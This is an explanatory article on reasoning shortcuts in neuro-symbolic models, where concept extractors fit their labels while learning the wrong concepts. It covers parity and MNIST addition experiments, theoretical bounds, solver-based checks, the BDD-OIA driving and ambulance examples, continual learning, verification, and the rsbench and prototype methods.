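Even when a wrong reading fits the data, training may not find it. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three-bit parity and digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training set. For parity, they fed the network the bits directly instead of images, so poor image recognition could not cause errors. For addition, they used 42,000 pairs of MNIST images.

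The definition of a shortcut applies to models that fit the labels perfectly, so the researchers wanted models that came close. They trained each design from different random starting points until they had 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95. Then they measured how many of these had learned a shortcut:

| Share of models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
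|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, bits read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, both digits read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Addition, digits read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(Thirty models cannot yield exactly 82.9 percent, so that figure probably rests on a slightly different number.)

The parity results are consistent with training picking one of the 65,536 fitting remappings at random, since it would then almost never pick the right one. But random choice would essentially never produce the results in digit addition, where about 5 × 10⁷⁸ remappings fit, yet one DeepProbLog model in 30 and about a sixth of the Semantic Loss models learned the right digits. Training must therefore favour some readings over others, so the count measures how ambiguous a task is, not the probability that a model will fail.

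The zeros in the table come from models with one shared reader. For parity, three separate readers would have left three shortcuts, and the experiment did not test whether the models would learn them. Processing each object separately also requires an input that divides into objects. For a photograph of a street, this means first locating the objects, either with hand-drawn boxes, which datasets seldom include, or with a detection network, which makes errors of its own.

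### When zero definite shortcuts means none at all

The counting theorem covers deterministic remappings, which give each true concept vector one reading. But an extractor can also spread probability over several readings, as in the earlier mixture of (3, 6) and (4, 5) that always gives 9. With a probabilistic inference layer, any mixture of fitting readings also fits, so a single deterministic shortcut yields infinitely many probabilistic ones if the extractor can express such mixtures.

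Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that when there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no hedging shortcuts either, provided the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality. Roughly, this means that hedging between concept vectors with different labels always lowers the model's confidence in its answer. DeepProbLog meets the condition. In digit addition, if it puts all its probability on (0, 1), it answers 1 with probability 1, and if it puts it all on (0, 2), it answers 2 with probability 1. If it splits its probability equally between the two, each answer gets only 0.5.

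Suppose the extractor is unrestricted. A model with the best possible fit gives every correct label a probability of 1. Under extremality, it can do this only if every concept vector with nonzero probability has the correct label. If one of these vectors, c, differs from the true vector g, then the remapping that sends g to c and leaves every other vector unchanged also fits the labels, so it is a deterministic shortcut. Therefore, if no deterministic shortcut exists, the model must put all its probability on the true concepts.

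An inference layer that rounded each concept to its most likely value before applying the rules would violate extremality. Given probability 0.6 on (0, 1) and 0.4 on (0, 2), it would predict 1 with full confidence, so training on the label would not push the 0.4 down. According to the 2026 overview, extremality holds for DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss, and Logic Tensor Networks that use standard families of fuzzy "and" and "or".

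The deterministic shortcuts are the same for every design, because all the designs apply the rules in the same way to concepts that are certain, but the mixtures differ. Under the rule "C₁ or C₂", an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) fully satisfies a probabilistic layer. A Logic Tensor Network uses only the degree to which each concept holds, here 0.5, and computes the truth of the rule as 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so it penalises this mixture even though it accepts either vector alone.

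### Error bounds for imperfect models

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The MNIST-EvenOdd experiments showed how much can go wrong without them. Other researchers have studied what a small label error implies about concept error.

*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure called knowledge complexity to describe how much a label narrows down the concepts. It is the number of concept vectors that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. If there are N possible vectors, a label can rule out at most N − 1, which leaves exactly one. Two-bit parity has a knowledge complexity of 2 out of a possible 3, and three-bit parity has 4 out of 7. The rule y = 2C₁ + C₂ reaches the maximum of 3.

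They prove that whenever knowledge complexity is below the maximum, some unrestricted extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk. Risk here means the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. A model can have an enormous concept risk while misreading only a modest share of its inputs, if it is very confident in those misreadings. The theorem therefore does not show that most concepts will be wrong, and it does not apply to restricted extractors. Three-bit parity, for example, is well below the maximum complexity but has no shortcuts with a shared reader.

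Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, analyse the restricted case, in which one network reads each of k objects separately. Their condition, k-unambiguity, requires that for any two different values, k copies of one have a different label from k copies of the other. Addition satisfies this, because two 3s and two 4s have different sums. Three-bit parity does too, since (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the labels 0 and 1. Two-bit parity fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0, which lets the model flip both bits.

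Under k-unambiguity, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most proportional to the label error raised to the power 1/k. Leaving constants aside, a label error of 1 percent is compatible with a concept error of 10 percent for two objects and about 22 percent for three. The concept error can be this much larger because one misreading can hide another. The condition guarantees a wrong label only when all k objects have the same true value and the network misreads them all in the same way. If the network misreads a fraction ε of individual images this way, the frequency of guaranteed label errors is proportional to only ε^k. The number of training examples the theorem requires therefore grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k. Halving the tolerated concept error takes at least four times as many examples for pairs and eight times as many for triples.

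For the bound to hold, the data must also include inputs with identical objects. The overview says the bound holds for any training distribution, but MNIST-EvenOdd is a counterexample, because it has 35 shortcuts even though it uses addition and a shared reader. The bound makes sense if the objects are drawn independently, so that pairs such as (3, 3) occur.

He and Li (2025) offer a test that does not depend on identical objects. They treat the rules and the training labels as constraints on the reading and prove that the task is learnable if and only if exactly one reading satisfies them. If several do, the concept error that remains even with unlimited data depends on how much those readings disagree. In MNIST-AddMul with products alone, for instance, the readings that fit agree only about 0, the one digit that DeepProbLog learned to recognise there. He and Li count only solutions that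 differ on the training distribution, so their test does not detect a reading that is wrong only on unseen combinations.

### Two checks to run before training

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rules, the data and the type of extractor, so a developer can look for them before training. Checking every possible remapping is infeasible beyond toy cases, because an unrestricted extractor has 256 of them for two bits, about 17 million for three and 18 quintillion for four.

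The rsbench benchmark suite, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, includes a tool called countrss that counts the solutions of a logical formula instead of enumerating remappings. The solutions are exactly the remappings that give the correct labels, each written as a table of 0s and 1s with a row for each true concept value and a column for each predicted value. Exact counting is usually too slow, so countrss uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC, which divides the solutions at random into roughly equal cells, counts the solutions in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells. The result is close to the true count with high probability.

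Marconato and colleagues note that countrss assumes that the model processes objects separately, because otherwise the formula would need far more variables than current solvers can handle. The tool is also limited by the number of true concept vectors it has to consider. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, the 2026 paper by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, gives the example of a visual-pattern task whose 18 three-valued concepts make about 387 million vectors.

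Takemura and his co-authors propose a check that looks for a single counterexample. They use Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming in which the user describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver lists all the solutions. The developer enters the concept values, the task's constraints and the intended reading. The procedure first confirms that the intended reading satisfies the constraints, then forbids that reading and searches for another. If it finds one, the developer has a concrete shortcut to examine. If the search finishes without finding one, this proves that the constraints allow only the intended reading.

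They ran the search on eight benchmark tasks, once for all readings and once for one-to-one readings, which give every true value a different predicted value. For the four digit tasks, it found these shortcuts:

| Task | All readings | One-to-one readings |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (two-bit parity) | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |

The figures for MNIST-EvenOdd match the solutions of its equations. MNIST-Half shows why the choice of column matters. It uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. Both readings give two different digits the same value, so a search restricted to one-to-one readings misses them and finds no shortcuts. The theory in the paper mostly assumes one-to-one readings, but trained models often read several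 digits as the same one, so a developer should search all readings.

Checking swaps by hand can miss shortcuts, so the full search is still needed. The paper gives an example with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, in which each symbol must be one more than the one before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Although swapping any two values breaks a constraint, moving all three one step round the circle in either direction breaks none, so two shortcuts remain.

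Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but every known method for ruling out all shortcuts takes time exponential in the size of the task in the worst case. In the experiments, each search took only about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. But the solver stopped after 10,000 readings, and for the four tasks that did not involve digits, the researchers replaced the training data with two to eight invented examples. Because fewer examples impose fewer constraints, finding no shortcuts would have meant that the full training set left none either. Instead, the solver found at least 10,000 in each of the four tasks, which does not show how many the full data would leave.

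When the search finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a concept value that the shortcut misreads, fixes it to its intended reading (in practice, by annotating it) and searches again. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. MNIST-EvenOdd needed two, the same number of digits that Marconato and colleagues had supervised. A simplified driving task with 21 concepts needed 21, which amounts to annotating every concept. The procedure did not succeed on two other tasks within 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues relate one of these failures to the difficulty of finding a smallest repair. But the implementation was probably at fault, because each round fixes a new value, so the procedure as they describe it should need at most 21 rounds for one task and 8 for the other.

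The Answer Set Programming check also assumes that the model reads a given value the same way wherever it appears, so it finds one shortcut in two-bit parity rather than 15. For three-bit parity with a shared reader, it would correctly find none. But that result would not apply if the developer then trained a network that reads all three bits together, since every such model in the 2023 experiment learned a shortcut.

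### The assumptions outside benchmarks

All these results assume that the concepts are complete, meaning that together they determine the label, that the rules are correct, that the labels are free of noise, and that each input shows its concepts unambiguously. Digit addition and the other rsbench tasks largely satisfy these assumptions by design. The parity task is an easy place to see what happens when one of them fails.

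If the designer's rule is wrong, the only reading that fits the labels can be a wrong one. For example, the rule might give the label 1 to rows with an odd number of 1s when the people who recorded the labels gave it to rows with an even number. With three bits and a shared reader, the intended reading then gets every label wrong, and the only reading that gets every label right is the one that flips all the bits. The Answer Set Programming procedure reports an error if the intended reading violates a constraint, but it can catch this mistake only if the constraints include the recorded labels. For the digit tasks, Takemura and colleagues took the constraints from the rules alone.

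If 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random, a DeepProbLog model that reads every bit correctly and with certainty gives those labels a probability of zero, which makes the training loss infinite. The best fit gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.95 and the opposite answer 0.05. Since the rules are fixed, the model can achieve this only by becoming uncertain about bits that are clear in the image. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that when the same concepts can come with different labels, the best-fitting models may all be uncertain about the concepts, so a count of definite readings does not describe them.

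When the designer leaves out a concept, the model can learn the wrong meaning for a named one. Suppose the parity label depends on three bits but the designer names only two. An extractor that sees the whole image can still get every label right if it reads the first bit correctly and uses the "second bit" to record whether the second and third bits differ. A person reading the explanation could not tell that a third bit was involved. The 2026 overview describes the case where the model's concepts and the true concepts are different sets as unexplored, and predicts that shortcuts will be more common there.

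Flaws such as wrong labels weaken guarantees that a model will learn the right concepts more than they weaken warnings that it may not. The guarantees need every assumption to hold. But if the rules treat two concepts alike, a model can swap them without affecting its fit, whether or not some labels are wrong.

Researchers have published little direct evidence on how often the assumptions hold in real data. Marconato and colleagues provided one of the few checks in 2023, using BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images annotated with 21 concepts and four driving actions. In many images labelled "turn left", the annotations mark the concepts that the rules require for a left turn as absent. The annotations, the rules and the label cannot all be right for such an image, so a model that matches the annotations cannot also predict the given label. Every version of DeepProbLog that the researchers trained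 on this dataset, with or without concept supervision, predicted that those concepts were absent.

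## A driving task: stopping for a pedestrian and reporting a red light

The usual illustration of a reasoning shortcut is a simplified version of the BDD-OIA driving task. A model uses a dashcam image to decide whether the car should stop or go. It has two yes-or-no concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and one rule that the car stops if either is present and otherwise goes.

The rule has the same form as "C₁ or C₂" in the discussion of the parity task, so if all four combinations of concepts occur in the data, 27 remappings fit and 26 of them are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues follow one of these through in their 2026 overview. The symbol "red light" responds to pedestrians as well as to red lights, and the symbol "pedestrian" never responds to anything:

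| In the image | Correct action | Concept detected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | None | Nothing requires a stop (true) |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light | The light is red (false) |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | The light is red (true) |
| Both | Stop | Red light | The light is red (true, but omits the pedestrian) |

The car does the right thing in every row. Checking its explanations at ordinary red lights would also reveal no errors. The explanation is false only when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is not red.

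Classifying each object separately removed every shortcut from digit addition with complete data, but it would not do so here. Suppose a detector cuts each object out of the image and one network classifies the cut-outs one by one. A cut-out of a pedestrian has to trigger "pedestrian", "red light" or both, since otherwise the car would not stop. A cut-out of a red light has the same three options. That leaves 3 × 3 = 9 ways to label the two objects, 8 of them wrong. The network can tell people and traffic lights apart perfectly and still give them the wrong labels, because the rule treats the two labels the same way.

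### Real dashcam images

BDD-OIA, a dataset that Yiran Xu and colleagues released in 2020, contains frames from real driving videos. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that serve as reasons for those actions. The version that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023 has about 16,000 training frames, 2,000 validation frames and 4,500 test frames.

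The rules are longer than in the simplified task but have the same weakness. A left turn requires at least one of three favourable concepts, such as a left lane or a green light for turning left, and none of three unfavourable concepts, such as an obstacle on the left. Of the 64 combinations of these six concepts, 7 permit the turn and 57 do not, so even the label "turn left" is consistent with seven different explanations. According to the 2023 study, the whole task has 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)² fitting remappings, or about 10⁹⁰³.

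The researchers tested only DeepProbLog on this dataset because it was the only one of their three designs that guarantees that its outputs obey the rules, which matters in driving. An object-detection network, pretrained on other images, turned each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network predicted all 21 concepts from that list.

They compared DeepProbLog with two baselines. One is a concept bottleneck model by Sawada and Nakamura, which learns extra, unnamed concepts alongside the 21 named ones and feeds both into a linear layer. In the other, the researchers trained the extractor on concept annotations alone, froze it, and then applied the rules. The scores are F1-scores on the test set, averaged over the four actions or the 21 concepts and over ten runs:

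| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concepts only, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

A developer who chose the model with the highest action score would pick DeepProbLog with the entropy term. Its concept score is more than 12 points below that of the same model trained with concept supervision, so its explanations would be considerably worse.

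Plain DeepProbLog's concept score of 39.4 is well above the near-zero scores on MNIST-EvenOdd, and even the extractor trained only on concepts reached just 60.3. Roughly 40 points of the shortfall therefore come from difficult images, faulty annotations and limits of the network, while the other 21 or so were lost by training on labels alone. The concept score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.2, against 0.1 for the action score, as expected if different runs settled on different concepts that predict the actions about equally well.

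These models are not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, which requires a perfect fit to the training labels. They show the same failure in a weaker form. The averages also say little about pedestrians in particular. The study's table of concept counts lists 5,381 red lights but only 163 people, so the concept "person" could be almost useless without much effect on any overall measure of correct readings. (The table also lists 5,255 riders and only 233 cars, which is odd for dashcam footage, so some of its rows may be out of order.)

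### Collapsed reasons and unusable left turns

The researchers made a confusion matrix for each action, using the training images, to see what the models had learned. Each row is a true combination of concepts and each column a predicted one, so a model that predicts every combination correctly has entries only on the diagonal. For some actions, plain DeepProbLog predicted the same combination whatever the image showed, so all the entries fell in a single column. A driver who asked why the car had taken one of these actions would get the same reason every time.

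Concept supervision moved most of the entries towards the diagonal, but it failed for left turns. Many images labelled "turn left" are annotated as having none of the three favourable concepts, so concept supervision teaches the network to give these concepts low probabilities. Suppose it gives each one a probability of 0.05 and correctly finds nothing that forbids the turn. The rules would then give the left turn a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, even though the image is labelled "turn left". Training on the label raises the probability of at least one of the concepts, but training on the annotations lowers all three, and the annotations had the stronger effect in the 2023 experiments.

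This conflict probably accounts for part of the 3.2 points of action score that DeepProbLog lost when the researchers added concept supervision. The loss is small but much larger than the variation between runs. The baselines suggest that the action score rises with the labels' influence on the extractor. It was 64.8 when the labels had no influence, 68.2 when they shared it with the annotations, and 71.4 when only the labels counted. The rules were the same in all three cases, so DeepProbLog's last few points came from adjusting the concepts to suit the actions.

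Some of that adjustment may correct bad annotations, and some may give concepts new meanings. For example, if a driver stopped because a police officer raised a hand, and none of the 21 concepts covers this, an accurate extractor detects nothing that would justify stopping. An extractor trained on labels can learn to switch on "red light" instead. The concept bottleneck model also had unnamed concepts, which could carry whatever the named ones missed. This may be why it scored well on both measures, but if so, each of its decisions rests partly on features that no one can read. The experiment does not separate these causes, so the 3.2-point gap cannot be attributed entirely to making explanations truthful. The gap might be smaller with better annotations.

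### Reusing the concepts in an ambulance

Named concepts let a developer train the extractor once and combine it with new rules. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with an autonomous ambulance that may cross a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian in the road. This rule is correct, but suppose the developer combines it with the extractor from the first table. When there is a pedestrian in the road, the extractor will output "red light" and no "pedestrian", and the ambulance will follow the rule and drive on.

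Not all of the 26 shortcuts are equally harmful here. In an emergency, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian whenever the extractor describes a scene containing one as "red light only". Working through the 27 remappings gives this breakdown:

| Behaviour of the ambulance in an emergency | Remappings |
|---|---|
| Drives at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene | 15 |
| Never does so, but stops needlessly at red lights | 8 |
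| Always acts correctly, with some wrong concepts | 3 |
| Always acts correctly, with correct concepts | 1 |

The counts are not probabilities, but they show why the number of shortcuts is a poor measure of risk. All 27 models behave identically before the new rule is added. Existing methods treat all shortcuts as equally bad, so Marconato and colleagues list developing remedies that focus on the most harmful confusions as an open problem.

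### Learning one task after another

Concepts can also go wrong during later training. In continual learning, a model learns a sequence of tasks without being able to store all the earlier data. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the tasks share concepts, and introduced the idea of reasoning shortcuts to neuro-symbolic AI.

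One of their benchmarks splits digit addition into nine tasks. The first contains the sums 0 and 1, the next 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17. The last task contains only the digits 7, 8 and 9. When DeepProbLog is trained only on the current task, it begins to forget small digits at the task with sums 10 and 11, because those digits gradually disappear from the data.

A common remedy for forgetting is to keep a few old examples and mix them into later training. Forgetting is worst in a neural network's final layers, and DeepProbLog replaces those layers with fixed rules, which cannot be forgotten. But the replayed examples normally include only labels, and a model that uses a shortcut can still predict those correctly.

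A second benchmark shows how this happens. In its simplified form, the model predicts whether two objects have the same colour. Suppose the first task has only grey and red objects, and the model learns both colours correctly. The second task has only green and blue objects. The model can now classify green as "grey" and blue as "red" and still get every pair in the second task right, along with every replayed pair from the first. If a later task shows a grey object beside a green one, the model will predict that they have the same colour, and its explanation will be that both are grey.

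The labels do little to prevent this. With grey and red fixed and four colour names available, the second task requires only that green and blue get different names. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do that, and only one is correct. Adding the mixed pairs would leave two of these, the correct one and the one that swaps green and blue.

The paper's remedy, called COOL, annotates the concepts in a small number of examples and then penalises later changes in the concept predictions, a step called concept rehearsal. A theorem supports this second step. After t tasks, the model's average loss on labels is at most

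(1/t) · (loss on the current task) + ((t − 1)/t) · [(previous model's loss on earlier tasks) + γ · (total change in concept predictions on earlier examples)],

where γ is a constant that depends on the network, the rules and the data. If the concept predictions barely change, the model stays about as good at the old tasks as it was. The bound concerns only labels, however. A model that reads pedestrians as red lights can have a low loss, and rehearsal would then preserve the error. Marconato and colleagues accordingly stress that remembering concepts is worthwhile only if they were good to begin with, which is what the annotations are for.

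They tested COOL with DeepProbLog and with concept-based models on three benchmarks. It learned better concepts and predicted labels more accurately than existing continual-learning strategies, both on past tasks and on data unlike the training data. The comparison favours COOL to the extent that it uses concept annotations, but the paper argues for using them because replaying labels does not protect concepts that the labels never determined.

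A similar problem arises in the driving task if a developer adds a third concept, "stop sign", and the rule that the car must stop at one. According to the overview, the extractor may then treat stop signs as red lights too. With three interchangeable reasons to stop, 7 of the 8 concept combinations share the label "stop", and the number of remappings that fit the labels rises from 27 to 7⁷ = 823,543.

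### Proving that a car always stops for pedestrians

Wrongly grounded concepts can also undermine formal verification, which aims to prove that a network has some property for every possible input. A common method translates the network and the property into a logical formula and searches for an input that violates the property. The search either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists, which proves the property.

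The difficulty is to state the property. No one can write down in terms of pixels what every stop sign looks like. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second network for this, called a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a network that recognises stop signs, the property becomes:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

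A proof of this statement covers every image in which g detects a stop sign, but not images in which g misses one that is there.

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians and uses the car's own "pedestrian" concept as g. The proof will succeed whatever the concept responds to, because the rule already says that "pedestrian" implies "stop". It succeeds even for the model in the first table, whose "pedestrian" symbol never fires, because no image can then be a counterexample. In the same way, one could prove that the ambulance never drives on when "pedestrian" fires, although it would drive at real pedestrians.

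Xie and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. To avoid systematic errors, they advise training the specification network on a different dataset from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. If a reference network had learned from images annotated for pedestrians, the search could expose the shortcut by finding an image in which that network detects a pedestrian and the ambulance drives on. But different data would not be enough if both networks had learned "pedestrian" only from stop-or-go labels, because the rule they share could give both the same shortcut. An independent check therefore needs concept annotations, though the car's developer does not have to collect them.

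### If only the decisions matter

Marconato and colleagues write that reasoning shortcuts are not an issue if people want nothing from a model except accurate decisions that obey the rules. This largely covers a car that only has to stop and go correctly. On BDD-OIA, that goal would even favour training without concept supervision, since the action scores were higher without it.

The reply holds only as long as the rules stay the same and the car encounters only combinations of concepts it saw in training. A developer who accepts it also gives up the explanations, which are often the reason for choosing a neuro-symbolic model, and should not show users the concepts as reasons for the car's decisions.

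Users should not be able to correct the model's concepts either. Suppose the car has stopped for a pedestrian and displays "red light". A passenger sees that the light is green and corrects the concept. The correction is accurate, but the model never registered the pedestrian, so it now has no reason to stop and the car goes. Marra and colleagues count the ability to correct a symbol among the advantages of explicit reasoning, but it is safe only if the other symbols are correct too.

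### Tracing "red light" back to the pixels

Another reply is that a fuller explanation would expose the error. If the model also marked the pixels it used to predict "red light", and they showed a person on a crossing, a user could see the mistake. The overview itself lists the ability to trace concepts back to the input as a benefit of neuro-symbolic models.

No one seems to have tested this idea on BDD-OIA. The 2023 study found the bad concepts by comparing predictions with annotations. For diagnosis without annotations, the overview recommends training several models and checking whether their concepts agree, and it does not mention tracing in that advice.

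The idea is plausible for the pedestrian example. If the model reads every pedestrian as a red light, a reviewer might notice from only a few images, which is far less work than annotating thousands. But the reviewer must choose images with a pedestrian and no red light. When both are present, pixels on the traffic light would look like a sound reason for reporting a red light, even if the model would have reported one without them.

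Tracing is less promising for concepts that occupy the same part of the image. The marked region can show that a concept depends on the wrong object, but often can't show that it has the wrong meaning. A model that confused red lights with green ones would mark the traffic light in either case. On BDD-OIA, "left lane" and "solid line on the left" both concern the same strip of road, and "road clear" refers to an absence, which has no pixels to mark.

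### Adding rules that tell the concepts apart

The shortcut exists because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so a developer could add a rule that distinguishes them. Marconato and colleagues suggest one that forbids "red light" and "green light" from being true together. If an image shows a pedestrian and a green light, a model that recognises the green light but reads the pedestrian as a red light would break this rule. The added rule has no effect unless the data include such images.

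It also works in only one direction. If, as before, the network reads objects one at a time and recognises green lights correctly, the new rule forces it to report a pedestrian only as "pedestrian". But it can still report a red light as "red light", "pedestrian" or both, because red lights do not appear with green ones and so the new rule never applies to them. This leaves three of the nine readings. An ambulance with one of the two remaining shortcuts would stop needlessly at red lights, but it would not drive at pedestrians. If the network reads the whole image at once, the rule achieves less, because the network can name pedestrians correctly beside a green light and wrongly everywhere else.

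The added rule must also be true. At many junctions, the light for one lane is red while the light for another is green. If the rule excludes this case, the model would have to misclassify one of the lights, so the developer would need separate concepts for each lane.

Training on the ambulance's decisions as well as the car's would be more effective. Together, the two rules distinguish a red light alone from any scene with a pedestrian, which reduces the 27 remappings to 4. The three remaining shortcuts only confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light. Adding the stop-sign rule had the opposite effect because it introduced another interchangeable reason to stop. A new rule helps only if it distinguishes between the confused concepts.

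There is little evidence on how well such editing works in practice. Some of the BDD-OIA rules already tied concepts to one another, such as the rule that the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle, but DeepProbLog still scored only 39.4 on concepts. Marconato and colleagues add that experts may not be available to supply new rules, and that in some tasks any extra rule that excluded the wrong meanings would also exclude the right ones. In August 2026, the overview still listed rule editing as untested on every group of benchmarks it covered.

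According to the same overview, researchers have tried four other remedies on BDD-OIA: concept supervision, the entropy term, prototypes, and training on concepts inferred backwards from the labels. None of these prevented all shortcuts. The overview lists no BDD-OIA results for multi-task training, reconstruction, contrastive learning, smoothing or separate processing of objects. Reconstruction looks especially hard because a decoder would have to redraw a whole street scene, and the overview says it would probably need extra information such as the outline of each pedestrian.

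## Kandinsky patterns: tying each concept to a few labelled examples

In the driving task, an extra rule could help to tell pedestrians from red lights. In the Kandinsky task, inspired by the paintings of Wassily Kandinsky, an extra rule cannot help if it only compares objects with one another, because no such rule can tell red from blue. The names must come from another source, such as a few labelled examples, which take little effort to produce.

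Each input consists of three small images with three objects in each. Every object is a square, circle or triangle, and is red, yellow or blue. An image has one of three colour patterns: all the same, all different, or exactly two alike. The same three patterns apply to shape. The label is positive if all three images have the same colour pattern or all three have the same shape pattern.

Suppose a network reads each object separately and the data include every combination. The network can rename the colours in any of 6 ways and the shapes in any of 6 ways without changing any comparison. It can also report colours as shapes and vice versa, because the rule treats the two alike. That gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 readings that fit, only one of which is intended, so there are at least 71 shortcuts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that an earlier formal account of such symmetries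 does not directly cover this task, because that account assumes all concepts share one set of values.

These shortcuts damage explanations to different degrees. Suppose the label is positive because the three shapes differ in every image. If a model confuses red with blue, its explanation for the label is still correct, although it mislabels the colours of individual objects. But if it swaps shape and colour, the explanation becomes that the three colours differ, which may be false in every image.

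### What rsbench contains and measures

The task belongs to rsbench, the suite that includes the shortcut counter mentioned in the discussion of parity. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects eight tasks: three in arithmetic, three in logic and two in driving. Most have a generator that produces new data, including combinations of concepts missing from the training set. The tasks also provide concept annotations, so researchers can score a model's concepts for accuracy and F1.

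The suite adds a score for concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of different concept values that occur in the annotations or the predictions, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. A model that uses only three of the ten digits scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For Kandinsky patterns, rsbench combines shapes and colours into one code before counting, but it can also score them separately.

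In the first experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks with three models that have no rules. These were a concept bottleneck model with 20 annotated examples, a plain neural network, and a small network on top of CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text. The results on Kandinsky patterns, with F1-scores out of 100, were:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
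|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 36 | 59 | 0.00 |
| Plain network | 72 | 33 | 0.17 |
| Network on CLIP | 99 | 32 | 0.00 |

Neither neuro-symbolic model identified the concepts much better than chance, which is one in three for both shape and colour. The concept scores in the last two rows are weaker evidence because those networks have no named concepts. The researchers inferred them with linear probes, which can misjudge what a network has learned. The bottleneck model identified the concepts most accurately but failed at the task, probably because its linear layer cannot express the rule.

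For driving, the suite includes SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes with the same concepts as BDD-OIA. The researchers used it to test the ambulance example by replacing the traffic rules after training. Label F1 fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog and from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks. Logic Tensor Networks lost less even though their concept F1 was slightly lower, 46 against 49. An average concept score therefore does not predict how much performance will drop under a new rule.

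### Shortcuts that the collapse score misses

Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse score of zero on Kandinsky patterns but still got most concepts wrong. Collapse only measures whether a model uses all the available values, so a model that uses them all with the wrong meanings can still score zero.

Bortolotti and colleagues found a clearer case in four-bit parity, which has seven shortcuts when each bit has its own reader. DeepProbLog predicted 99 percent of the labels correctly with a collapse of 0.01, but it read only 51 percent of the bits correctly. Six of the seven shortcuts flip exactly two bits and so get half of them right. Bit accuracy near 50 percent is therefore expected if training is no more likely to reach the intended reading than any one shortcut.

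The score can also miss collapse itself. In a task with two equations over eight digits, DeepProbLog had a collapse score of 0.01, a digit accuracy of 11 percent and a digit F1 of 3. Always predicting the same digit would give an accuracy of about 10 percent and an F1 of about 2, so DeepProbLog was probably using very few digits for almost every input. A value counts as used if the model predicts it even once, so a few stray predictions can hide the collapse. A confusion matrix, which rsbench also produces, would show both problems.

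### How prototypes work

Andolfi and Giunchiglia, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, replace the extractor's final layer with a comparison to labelled examples. On Kandinsky patterns, the method has five steps:

1. The developer labels a few objects with their shape and colour.
2. A network converts the picture of each object into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a point in space. Shape and colour have separate networks.
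3. For each concept value, the model averages the embeddings of the labelled examples. This average, called the centroid, serves as the prototype.
4. For a new object, the model measures the squared distance d from its embedding to each centroid and converts the distances to probabilities: p(c | x) = exp(−d_c) / Σ exp(−d_c′), with the sum running over all values c′ of that concept.
5. The rules derive the label from these probabilities. Training reduces the error on the labels together with the error on labelled examples held back from the averages, and the model recomputes the centroids as the network changes.

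If the squared distances to "red", "yellow" and "blue" are 1, 2 and 5, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. To classify blue objects as red, the network would have to place them close to the labelled red objects and far from the labelled blue ones, even though they look much more like the blue ones.

The paper proves that the training signal from the rules pulls an embedding mainly towards prototypes that are already close to it, and presents this as an advantage over standard networks. But an ordinary softmax layer has the same property with respect to its own weights, so the proof does not explain the improvement. The important difference is that the centroids always stay at the labelled examples, while ordinary weights can take any values that fit the labels.

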